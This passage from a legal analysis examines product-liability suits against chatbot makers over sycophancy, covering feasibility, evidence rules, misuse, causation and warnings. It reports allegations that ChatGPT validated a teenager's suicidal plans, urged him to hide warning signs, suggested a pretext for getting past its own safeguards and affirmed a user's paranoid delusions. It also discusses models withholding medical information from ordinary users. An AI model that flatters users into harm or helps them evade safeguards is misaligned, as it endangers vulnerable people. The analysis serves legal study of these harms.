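The defendant may also say that the rival sells a different kind of product. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), a passenger injured in a Volkswagen van argued that an ordinary car would have protected her better. The Fourth Circuit rejected the comparison because the van's short front gave it so much room inside. A companion app could similarly argue that it should not have to behave like a reference tool, though even a companion can be warm without approving of every medical decision. The argument is much weaker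 for general-purpose chatbots, which compete for the same users and tasks.

Feasibility is the easier part of the plaintiff's case. The plaintiff can use a rival or older model to prove that a less sycophantic chatbot was possible, but a jury still has to decide whether that design was safer overall.

### When a fix makes a chatbot cold or unhelpful

Gringras argues in *Defensive AI* that barring a chatbot from giving medical advice, the simplest way to prevent bad advice, can also be dangerous. He describes a patient with headaches, weight loss and fading peripheral vision, which together suggest a tumor. The chatbot tells her that headaches are common and that screens strain the eyes, so she feels reassured and does not see a doctor.

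Gringras reports that six leading models would give doctors important medical information that they withheld from ordinary users. He thinks a vague answer can be worse than none, because it removes the worry that would have sent the patient to a clinic. If he is right, a model that hedges about everything is not a reasonable alternative to one that flatters. Someone whose medicine is causing a dangerous side effect needs to be told to call their doctor today.

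In the earlier worked example, the candid model prevented 100 injuries a year. If it did so by discouraging everyone from stopping a drug, and 100 other people were injured because they kept taking a drug that was harming them, it would be no safer than the sycophantic model. A plaintiff's expert should therefore test the proposed design on people who are right to stop as well as on people who are wrong to. Chen and colleagues took a similar precaution in their work on Claude, rejecting any method that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. They also warn that fixing one problem can worsen another.

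Another objection is that a less sycophantic model may seem cold, but there is less evidence for this one. Many people did find GPT-5 cold after GPT-4o, and a suicidal person might stop talking to a chatbot that seems indifferent. But within about a week of the launch, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues had found that training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic, so the two traits are connected, but OpenAI's adjustment suggests that a developer who measures both can change one without much affecting the other. OpenAI described the adjustment as subtle, so a larger one might have increased sycophancy.

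### Does a safeguard elsewhere in the product settle the matter?

Gringras makes a stronger claim about feasibility than most writers. In his example, the chatbot already gives doctors the full answer but not other users, so he describes the alternative design as "already built, tested, and running in production." He says extending it to everyone else would only require implementing what has already been invented.

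He was writing about withheld medical information, but his argument also applies to sycophancy. Suppose the user in the medication case asks the chatbot whether a friend should stop the same medicine, and it gives a sensible warning. The chatbot evidently has the knowledge and can express it politely, but does not do so when the user has already decided. The expert test described earlier, which varies only what the user wants, would then both prove the disposition and reveal the alternative design.

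The experiments by Chen and colleagues show that a candid answer to one version of a question does not prove that anyone knew how to get it reliably in the other. Their agents started from the position Gringras describes, with a small model that could already give a candid answer when nobody pressed it. Yet the best methods in the two intact runs closed less than a third of the gap. A larger company with more time could do better, and OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5, but implementation can still be most of the work.

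The argument is stronger for separate safeguards that a company can switch on. Tech Justice Law alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message for risk in real time and that ChatGPT automatically tried to block requests for forbidden images. Alice allegedly expressed suicidal thoughts about 41 times between January 2024 and July 2025, yet the system never ended or blocked a conversation. If these allegations are true, OpenAI could hardly claim that it had no way to detect such messages.

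OpenAI could still claim that it had good reasons to respond differently, because ending a conversation with a person in crisis may take away the only contact they have that night, a greater loss than being refused a forbidden image. The existing safeguard shows that OpenAI could have intervened, but not that ending the conversation would have been safer than alternatives such as a message from a trained human or a reply that kept recommending help after Alice refused it.

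### Later fixes as evidence

GPT-5 came out about five weeks after Alice Carrier died. Her mother's lawyers would want a jury to hear that OpenAI then cut sycophancy by more than half, but whether they can present that evidence depends on the court and the type of claim.

Courts have long restricted evidence of later repairs, because companies might hesitate to fix a danger if the fix could be used against them. California's version, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, bars such evidence as proof of negligence or "culpable conduct." In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the section does not apply to strict liability. The plaintiff blamed an aluminum gearbox for an off-road vehicle's plunge into a canyon, and the manufacturer switched to iron after the accident. The court allowed the jury to hear about the switch, reasoning that a mass producer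 would not forgo an improvement, and risk many more injuries and lawsuits, just to keep it out of evidence.

That reasoning fits OpenAI well, since it faces dozens of suits and competes partly on how its models behave. It would have improved GPT-4o whatever the evidence rules were. The evidence rules may affect what developers publish more than what they fix. Plaintiffs can use any before-and-after sycophancy scores a company releases, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to improve the model without publishing them.

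*Ault* also makes the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product more important, because the outcome affects how the GPT-5 figures can be used. If Judge Schulman followed Judge Kuhl and dismissed the strict liability claims, section 1151 would bar the use of the figures to prove negligence. If both types of claim went to trial, he could tell jurors to consider the figures only for strict liability, but they would find that instruction hard to follow.

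Federal courts are stricter. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars using safety measures taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. A judge may admit them for other purposes, but may admit them to prove that a precaution was feasible only if the defendant disputes its feasibility. In *Gauthier v. AMF* (1986), a case about a snow thrower, the Ninth Circuit held that a manufacturer does not dispute feasibility merely by arguing that a safer design was not worth its drawbacks.

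OpenAI could use that ruling in *Lyons*, the federal case over Stein-Erik Soelberg's death. It could concede that a less sycophantic model was feasible, argue that the change would have made ChatGPT worse for most people, and ask the judge to exclude evidence about GPT-5. The families in the state cases might still be able to show their jury the GPT-5 figures.

Neither rule covers a change made before the injury. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in April 2025, before Alice's injury, so her mother can use the withdrawal as evidence without relying on *Ault*. For someone injured while the update was live, the withdrawal would be a later fix. Rule 407 also does not exclude evidence of other companies' improvements, though a rival's model from 2026 would be weak evidence of what was feasible in 2025.

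Federal courts have often admitted a company's post-accident investigations and reports, even when they excluded the repair that followed. The plaintiffs in *Lyons* might therefore get GPT-4o's test score of 0.145 into evidence without GPT-5's 0.052. They would then need another comparison, perhaps a rival model from the summer of 2025, to show the jury that 0.145 was too high.

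## Foreseeable misuse, user conduct and causation

A developer that cannot deny a safer model was feasible will often blame the user. It can argue that the user broke its rules, ignored good advice or would have come to harm anyway. OpenAI has made all three arguments about a 16-year-old who died by suicide.

### Which misuse a seller must expect

Sellers have to design for the way people actually use a product, including uses they would rather discourage. Comment m to section 2 of the Third Restatement limits liability to uses that a seller could reasonably foresee. In comment p's example, a student climbs the back of a wooden chair to reach a high shelf and falls when it tips. The chair maker is not liable, because the student's conduct was too unreasonable to design for. Standing on the seat is presumably different, because people commonly do that.

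A user's misuse can defeat a claim or reduce the damages. Suppose the user in the medication case had falsely told the chatbot that a doctor approved of stopping. A jury might find no defect, because a model does not have to be safe for people who deceive it in unusual ways. Or it might find a defect but treat the lie as a superseding cause, meaning an event so independent or extraordinary that it ends the developer's responsibility. In either case the user would recover nothing. The jury might instead hold the developer liable but reduce the damages because the user was partly at fault.

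In California, misuse is a complete defense only if the developer proves that it was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable," in the words of the standard jury instruction. The California Supreme Court held in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978) that a user's lesser carelessness reduces the damages, even in strict liability. A user who was 60% responsible for a $200,000 injury would collect $80,000. In Florida, which changed its law in 2023, the same user would generally collect nothing, because plaintiffs who are more than 50% at fault cannot recover. Texas has a similar rule.

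### A driver who relied on Autopilot

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the best example so far of a jury deciding who pays when someone relies too heavily on software. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's limit of 45 miles per hour and took the car to 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

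McGee admitted that he had been looking down and that driving safely was his job. Tesla argued that he was the sole cause of the crash. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida rejected that argument in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). According to the order, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" in three months, each of which suspended Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this behavior but did not significantly restrict his use.

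Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer, part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software also worked on rural roads like this one. The plaintiffs had evidence that General Motors already limited its competing system to suitable roads. McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Bloom reasoned that an injury can have more than one legal cause, and that a jury could find that Tesla's design had made drivers, and McGee in particular, complacent.

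In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)).

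Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other business groups argue that a reasonably safe product does not become unsafe because the most reckless customers misuse it. They warn that companies will leave out new safety features if adding one obliges them to add more. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general also asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

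The Chamber's worry about innovation is reasonable, but its account of the crash is too favorable to Tesla. The Chamber says McGee overrode every safety feature, although the parties disputed which features were still working. The plaintiffs also argued that the product encouraged McGee's inattention.

That theory fits sycophancy well. A chatbot that keeps telling people they are right gives them a reason to rely on it, and Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a sycophantic model more. A developer that trains a model to be agreeable should expect users to believe it.

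Most chatbot plaintiffs are users or their relatives, so the user's own fault can reduce or eliminate what they recover. Benavides's family did not have this disadvantage because she and Angulo were bystanders. If McGee had sued over his own injuries with the same split of fault, he would have collected 33% of his losses in California and nothing under Florida's current law. The first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash involved a driver who had been drinking, and the jury did not blame Tesla at all, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*.

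California courts have also been reluctant to let one person's carelessness end a case before trial. In a case published by FindLaw, a woman's children sued Daimler Trucks over her death in a crash because the company had built the truck involved without an available system that can brake when the driver fails to. The trial judge ended the case on grounds of proximate cause and duty of care, but the appeals court held that neither ground justified ending it.

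### What the Raines allege and how OpenAI answered

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. Their account is in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, and no jury has tested it.

Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for subjects such as geometry and chemistry. That fall he began telling it about his loneliness, his grandmother's death and eventually his thoughts of suicide. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day with it. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his despair, gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that when he wrote that he wanted his family to notice a sign of his plans and stop him, it urged him to hide the sign. He died on April 11, 2025.

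The Raines blame the same features of GPT-4o as Alice Carrier's mother does, along with changes to OpenAI's written rules. The 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, the first Model Spec required it to let people in distress feel heard, encourage them to seek support and not "change or quit the conversation." In February 2025, OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content but still barred the model from encouraging or enabling it.

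Whatever the case against hard stops, a rule that a model can't end a conversation makes sycophancy more dangerous, because a model that tends to agree with people will have many more chances to agree with something terrible.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April, yet no conversation ended because of them.

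In November 2025, OpenAI called Adam Raine's death a tragedy but said a "full reading" of the chats showed ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Insurance Journal (2025). OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* quotes the company describing his conduct as "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use."

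OpenAI also argued that Adam had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. It blamed the harm partly on his failure to heed warnings and get help. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*).

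The Raines say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, but some of those mentions could be in the referrals to help that OpenAI counts. OpenAI puts those referrals at more than 100, but there were 377 flagged messages. If every referral answered a different flagged message, somewhat more than a quarter of those messages got one. A jury would need to read what else ChatGPT wrote in the same replies.

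### Terms of use

OpenAI points out that its usage policies "prohibit the use of ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm," as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. Its terms also require users under 18 to have a parent's permission.

Banning a use does not make it unforeseeable. Companies mostly ban uses they expect, so the policy is better evidence that OpenAI foresaw these conversations than that it did not. The Model Spec is stronger evidence, because OpenAI could not have written instructions for answering people in distress without expecting some of them to use the chatbot. In Tesla's case, the design claim went to the jury despite the manual's restrictions.

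The company's later data support the same conclusion, including its estimate that over a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning. The Raines also cite an interview in which Sam Altman, its chief executive, estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT and then died. Altman's figure is a rough guess, and both figures became public after Adam's death, so neither proves what OpenAI knew in April 2025. The Raines' lawyers would want the company's internal figures from before then. The Model Spec dates from May 2024, before Adam's death, so it does not have this timing problem.

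A seller usually cannot escape strict liability by contract either. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), the California Supreme Court held that a car dealer's contractual limits on its liability did not protect it from an injured buyer's strict liability claim. OpenAI's terms could still help it argue shared fault, particularly against an adult who had read them. They could also affect what is foreseeable if the company enforced them well enough to make the banned conduct rare. The parental permission rule seems unlikely to make Adam's use less foreseeable, because his parents allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age.

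Someone who confides in a chatbot while distressed is therefore probably not misusing it. The same goes for the user in the medication case, who told a general-purpose assistant about a decision and believed the answer.

### Users who get around safeguards

OpenAI has a better argument about people who deliberately defeat its safeguards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for the altered machine. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a worker sue over a forklift whose overhead guard was designed to be removable, so making a guard easy to remove may itself be a design defect.

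The effort a misuse requires should matter for chatbots too. Someone who spends a weekend finding a technical way around a model's restrictions resembles the employer with the cutting tool. A teenager who gets an answer by giving a false reason for the question is closer to the forklift worker. McGee could clear his suspension just by putting the car in park for a moment, and one of the plaintiffs' experts criticized Tesla for allowing that.

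The Raines also allege that ChatGPT itself suggested a pretext under which it could answer. If that is true, OpenAI will struggle to argue that the evasion was extraordinary.

A model that accepts a thin excuse may be sycophantic. If a user has written about suicide for months and then claims to be asking for some innocent reason, a candid model would question the claim. An expert could test for this by giving the model the same excuse with and without the earlier messages. A model that accepts the excuse equally often in both cases is ignoring strong evidence that the user is in danger.

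This argument is limited because novelists, nurses, worried parents and others have legitimate reasons to ask about disturbing subjects, and a model that treated every user as a liar would insult them. The developer's position is strongest when nothing in the conversation contradicted the user's story.

### When the user attacks someone else

Courts treat criminal violence as a superseding cause more readily than any other later event. But under section 449 of the Second Restatement, a crime does not end the defendant's responsibility if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a company that sells a defective lock cannot escape liability for a burglary by arguing that the burglar caused the loss.

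The exception could apply to the killing of Suzanne Adams, 83, by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. The executor of her estate alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of Soelberg's delusions, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. If the defect was a tendency to confirm paranoid beliefs about particular people, the risk of violence against those people is arguably part of what made that tendency a defect.

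Adams's estate also has an advantage over her son's. Like Benavides, she was not the user, so a jury has no obvious reason to reduce the damages for any fault of her own. But her estate must connect the chatbot to a homicide, which most people with delusions never commit. In the separate federal case, Judge Seeborg noted that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to others in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged Soelberg's suicide.

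The April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded six others, also led to lawsuits. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of those killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, claiming that the company "knew this would happen," according to *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting* (Martin, 2026). Her claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn, according to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT in Deadly Florida State University*.

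She alleges that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. She wanted guardrails that would alert someone that police might need to investigate (PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available across the internet and had not encouraged anything illegal. In September 2026, the company asked the court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known about the planned attack and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented it (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

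On OpenAI's account, the case has little to do with sycophancy. Any student might ask when the student union is busy, and a candid model would give the same answer as a flattering one. Chabba's widow therefore relies on Ikner's messages taken together, alleging that OpenAI should have realized what "the combination of Ikner's inputs" would lead to, as quoted in Legal Reader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). She alleges a failure to detect danger, while Adams's estate alleges that the chatbot helped create it.

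Perhaps no OpenAI employee read the messages, but the company's computers processed every one. Courts have not settled whether a company "knows" what its chatbot has received, which complicates the argument that OpenAI could not have known. If a company does know, the next question is whether the messages, taken together, would have looked alarming before the shooting as well as after it.

OpenAI would still dispute that it had to act on such knowledge. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. That duty is based on the relationship between therapist and patient, and a Florida appeals court declined to adopt it in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991). The duty would also apply more readily to Adams than to strangers in a student union, because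 Soelberg was allegedly discussing a particular person.

Florida's government has been involved in disputes over both kinds of misuse. Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting, according to CyberScoop, and in June 2026 the state sued the company, accusing it of aiding and abetting mass shooters (NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). The next month, his office asked the Eleventh Circuit to overturn the verdict against Tesla. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, but OpenAI may cite the Tesla brief in its defense.

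### Suicide as a superseding cause

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation, so a careless defendant was not liable for it. The main exceptions are cases where the defendant's actions left the person unable to control the impulse, and cases where the defendant had a special duty to prevent suicide, as hospitals and jails do.

California's leading decision on the first exception is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A defendant can be liable for a suicide if their negligence caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the suicidal impulse. If the person could still control it, the suicide is a superseding cause. When a defendant deliberately caused serious mental distress, the plaintiff need only show that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

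A plaintiff suing over a chatbot would struggle to meet the negligence version, because months of planning may suggest that the user was in control of their actions. The plaintiff could answer that mental illness can produce careful plans, and that a maker should not escape liability just because its product strengthened suicidal thinking gradually.

*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) is another obstacle. A 24-year-old man died by suicide after receiving counseling from his church's pastors, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counselors who were not therapists had no such duty. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot owes a distressed user no more than a pastor does. That would be a good answer if the Raines complained only that ChatGPT failed to save Adam, but they mainly allege that it made things worse.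 The pastors would not have been free to encourage the man to die just because they had no duty to rescue him.

Drug cases are the closest product comparison. In *Tobin v. SmithKline Beecham*, Donald Schell had taken the antidepressant Paxil for about two days when he killed his wife, daughter and granddaughter and then himself. In 2001, a Wyoming jury found that the drug had helped cause both the killings and the suicide, and assigned 80% of the fault to the manufacturer and 20% to Schell. A chatbot affects its user through words instead of chemistry, so a jury may be more inclined to think that the user had a choice.

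Shared fault is hard to apply when the user's alleged fault is the act the defendant should have guarded against. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's highest court refused to let hospital staff blame a suicidal patient for injuring herself, because preventing that was part of their job. A chatbot company has less control over its users than a hospital has over its patients, so a court may not extend the rule to chatbot companies. Even if shared fault applied, California jurors would compare a 16-year-old's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, not an adult.

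### Would a less agreeable model have changed the outcome?

Even if the user's conduct was foreseeable, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the defect. In the medication case, this means showing that a safer model would have replied differently, that the user would then have kept taking the medicine, and that doing so would have kept them out of the hospital.

The probabilities of these steps must be multiplied together. The earlier estimate based on OpenAI's test scores gave a 64% chance that a safer model would not have praised a user whom the old one praised. Even if the user would certainly have stayed well on the medicine, causation is more likely than not only if a candid reply had a better than 78% chance of persuading them (0.5 ÷ 0.64). A user who received many flattering replies can more easily prove the first step, because a safer model would probably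 have changed at least some of those replies.

Statistics about all users can make causation look harder to prove. In the earlier worked example, 300 people were injured with the sycophantic model and 200 would have been injured with the candid one, so each of the 300 has only a one in three chance of having been hurt by sycophancy. With no other evidence, all 300 would lose, including the 100 whom the model injured. The Ninth Circuit took roughly this view in its 1995 ruling in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, about a morning sickness drug. Applying California law, it held that plaintiffs relying on statistics had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

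Evidence about the individual can change those odds. A user who was undecided until the chatbot praised the idea is more likely to be one of the 100 than one who had already thrown the pills away.

In *Benavides*, Judge Bloom sent the case to the jury despite uncertainty about what McGee would have done without Autopilot. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone anyway, and one called any firm opinion on that "speculative." But the plaintiffs did not have to rule out that possibility with certainty. They needed evidence that the design was more likely than not a substantial factor, and they had testimony about how it made drivers complacent.

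OpenAI's claim of more than 100 referrals matters more to causation than to misuse. OpenAI can argue that if Adam ignored good advice that often, better replies from a safer model would not have saved him. But ChatGPT allegedly gave this advice while also validating his plans, so the advice's failure is weak evidence of what consistent advice would have achieved.

Adam's history also supports both sides. The complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. A defendant generally has to take an injured person as it finds them, so his vulnerability is not a defense in itself. But the jury would have to consider whether he would have died that spring without ChatGPT. He had lived with suicidal thoughts for about five years, which shows both that they did not begin with the chatbot and that he had survived them until then.

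### Chat logs and replays

Few product cases have evidence as detailed as a chat log. A log shows what the user intended before each reply, what they wrote afterward and when each message was sent. In the medication case, it might show the user asking whether to stop, receiving praise and saying an hour later that they had thrown out the pills. It might also show that the user had decided to stop days before mentioning it.

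People do not tell a chatbot everything, so the chat log may leave out an argument at home or a doctor's phone call. Both sides can also pick from thousands of messages, so a jury should see long stretches of conversation rather than only the worst or best lines.

An expert can test the first link in the causal chain by replaying the conversation. The expert gives the original model and a safer one the conversation up to a given message, then collects many replies from each. Repeating this at several points shows how often, and at which points, the safer model would have responded differently.

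Bloom's order suggests how a court might decide whether jurors can see the results. Tesla's expert had tested other companies' cars to show that none would have avoided the crash. Under the rule for re-creations, a test must be "so nearly the same in substantial particulars as to afford a fair comparison." Bloom excluded tests in which cars approached another vehicle from behind at 25 miles per hour in daylight. She allowed nighttime tests in which cars approached the side of a parked vehicle at about 60 miles per hour, even though some details differed from the crash.

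Sending one alarming message to a new account resembles the daylight test. The Raines cite OpenAI's GPT-5 system card to show why the difference between a single message and a long conversation matters. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when tested with single prompts but 73.5% in longer conversations. Bloom allowed tests of rival cars into evidence, which suggests that an expert could also replay a conversation on a competitor's model.

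Replaying the conversation with a safer model cannot show what the user would have done next. Once the safer model gives a different answer, the user's real next message no longer fits, because it was a response to the original answer. The expert could have another model play the user, but the result would still be a guess about a particular person, even if it were presented as an experiment. The person's own past would be better evidence. If the user in the medication case had wanted to stop once before and had changed their mind when a pharmacist objected, a jury could reasonably infer that a candid chatbot would have had the same effect.

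## Warnings in a conversational product

A developer that sells an agreeable model can try to protect itself by warning users that the model tends to agree with them. If it doesn't warn them adequately, an injured user can sue for failure to warn without proposing a safer design. Zane Shamblin's parents make this claim, among others, against OpenAI. Their 23-year-old son died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they allege that adequate warnings about psychological dependency would have made him more skeptical, led him to seek help from people and prevented his death. Recent experiments suggest that making users more skeptical is much easier than achieving the other two effects.

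### What makes a warning adequate

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) sets out the state's test for failure to warn. The plaintiff must prove that experts knew or could have known of the risk when the company distributed the product. The risk must have posed a substantial danger in a foreseeable use, and ordinary consumers would not have recognized it. The plaintiff must also prove that the company did not warn of the risk adequately and that this failure was a substantial factor in the harm.

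This kind of strict liability resembles negligence because it requires that the risk was knowable. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court let manufacturers defend themselves with evidence of what was scientifically knowable at the time. Courts assume that a manufacturer has an expert's knowledge of its field, so OpenAI could hardly claim that sycophancy was unknowable when it released GPT-4o in May 2024, seven months after Sharma and colleagues' paper. The consequences of sycophancy were less clear, and OpenAI could argue that a link between flattery and psychosis was still speculative in 2024. That argument would be harder to make about the danger of a model agreeing with people's mistakes about their medicines.

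The jury usually decides whether a warning is adequate, and the instruction contains no checklist. In general, a good warning names the specific danger, appears where people will notice it and gives them a reason to act differently. It can also explain how to use the product safely. For sycophancy, that advice might be to describe the facts without revealing the answer you hope for, or to ask as if the question concerned a friend. Nobody seems to have tested whether people would follow such advice, but it is more useful than a general suggestion to be careful.

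### Would the user have heeded it?

A plaintiff who never received a warning has to prove that they would have followed one. Some states presume that they would have. *Corbo v. Taylor-Dunn Mfg. Co* (2014), a California Court of Appeal decision, explains that under this heeding presumption the defendant must produce evidence that the plaintiff would have ignored the warning. Kansas recognizes the presumption, according to JD Supra's *50 State Heeding Presumption Survey*. Nevada's highest court rejected it because people often fail to read warnings or ignore them, according to Butler Snow's *Do Warnings Work*. California does not recognize it either, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *A warning about your failure-to-warn case*, so the families suing in San Francisco would need evidence that the particular user would have followed a warning.

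Texas has the presumption but limits it. The dissent in *GMC v. Saenz on Behalf of Saenz*, a 1993 case about an overloaded truck, quotes a rule that a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the user was intoxicated or "lax in judgment." The majority refused to presume that someone who had ignored instructions that would have prevented the injury would have followed better ones. Chatbot developers may rely on that limit because their products usually carry some notice. The user in the medication case could reply that even if they had obeyed a notice about mistakes, they would not have known to distrust praise.

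The chat log may help show that the user would have heeded a warning, for instance if the user had once followed the chatbot's advice to ask a pharmacist about something else. OpenAI claims that Adam Raine ignored more than 100 suggestions to seek help, which would count against his parents on this point too.

### Warning people after the sale

A seller may also have to warn people about a danger it discovers later. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire quotes section 10 of the Third Restatement, which makes a seller liable for failing to give a warning after the sale if a reasonable seller would have given one. Four conditions determine what is reasonable:

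1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people at risk, who are probably unaware of it.
3. The seller can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

New Jersey imposes a similar duty, according to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*, and in California the duty to warn can last as long as the product is in use.

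The middle two conditions often defeat claims about old machines, because the manufacturer may be unable to trace their owners. A chatbot company has its customers' accounts and email addresses, and it can show them notices in the product. After OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in April 2025, it published two explanations of what had gone wrong, but a user whom the model had praised for stopping a medicine may never have read either. OpenAI could very cheaply have shown a notice in ChatGPT to everyone who had used that version, advising them to reconsider any decision it had endorsed. A user hospitalized a week later could reasonably argue that section 10 required such a notice.

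### From the footer to the parents

ChatGPT has long displayed a line near the text box telling users that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Regular users probably stop noticing the line because it is always there. Those who do read it will expect random errors, like a wrong date, but sycophantic errors tend to favor whatever the user already wants. The line therefore gives the user in the medication case no reason to be more suspicious of a reply because it pleased them.

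A notice at sign-up has room to explain all this, perhaps with an example. But people see it when they have nothing at stake and want to start using the product, possibly a year before they consider stopping a medicine.

A reminder that the chatbot is not human addresses a different misunderstanding. It could help someone who thinks a Character.AI therapist is a real therapist, but the user in the medication case already knows that they are talking to software. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who worry that such reminders could add to the distress of isolated people, who may have turned to a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to. The concern is plausible, but the paper does not test it experimentally.

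A warning inside the conversation comes at the right time, and models already advise users very often to consult a professional. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers from 41 models to mental health questions and found that 85% gave this advice. The rate was 95% when the questioner was a patient or caregiver, and 66% when the same case came from a clinician. Only 11% of the answers included a disclaimer that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was unqualified to give medical advice. So the user in the medication case might have received both praise and advice to call a doctor. A developer would call that advice a warning, but a recommendation that accompanies nearly every answer gives the user no sign that this particular decision is dangerous, and praise in the same reply weakens it further.

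Parents are better placed than a child using the chatbot to act on a warning, because the chatbot has not been flattering them. Similarly, under prescription drug law, a drug company usually warns the doctor rather than the patient, because the doctor can judge the risk and explain it. A notice to parents could describe the risks in advance or alert them when a child seems to be in danger. Both kinds of notice depend on the company knowing that the user is a child, and neither would help adult users. An alert may also expose something the child had good reason to keep private.

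### Why sycophancy is hard to warn about

Most warnings are about something people can recognize, such as a hot surface or the top step of a ladder, but users cannot recognize sycophancy in the same way. "That sounds like a good decision" reads the same whether the model has weighed the facts or would have approved of anything. Ordinary users see only one reply, so they cannot make the comparison across many replies that would reveal the difference.

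*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gave novices more and less sycophantic chatbots for a problem-solving task and found that the novices largely failed to notice how sycophancy affected the replies. One participant noticed that one chatbot warned about mistakes while the other just validated ideas, but thought "it could have been the way I prompted." Another rejected a correct criticism from the less sycophantic chatbot and then rated that chatbot unreliable.

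The model's manner may also contradict the warning. Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* argues that chatbots mislead people through their human-like replies rather than through tricks in the interface. A notice from the company has to compete with hundreds of messages that read as if a friend had written them. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), the California Supreme Court held that a drug company's aggressive promotion could cancel out its printed warnings. A plaintiff could argue that a model trained to reassure people undermines its developer's warnings in the same way, and more persistently than any salesperson.

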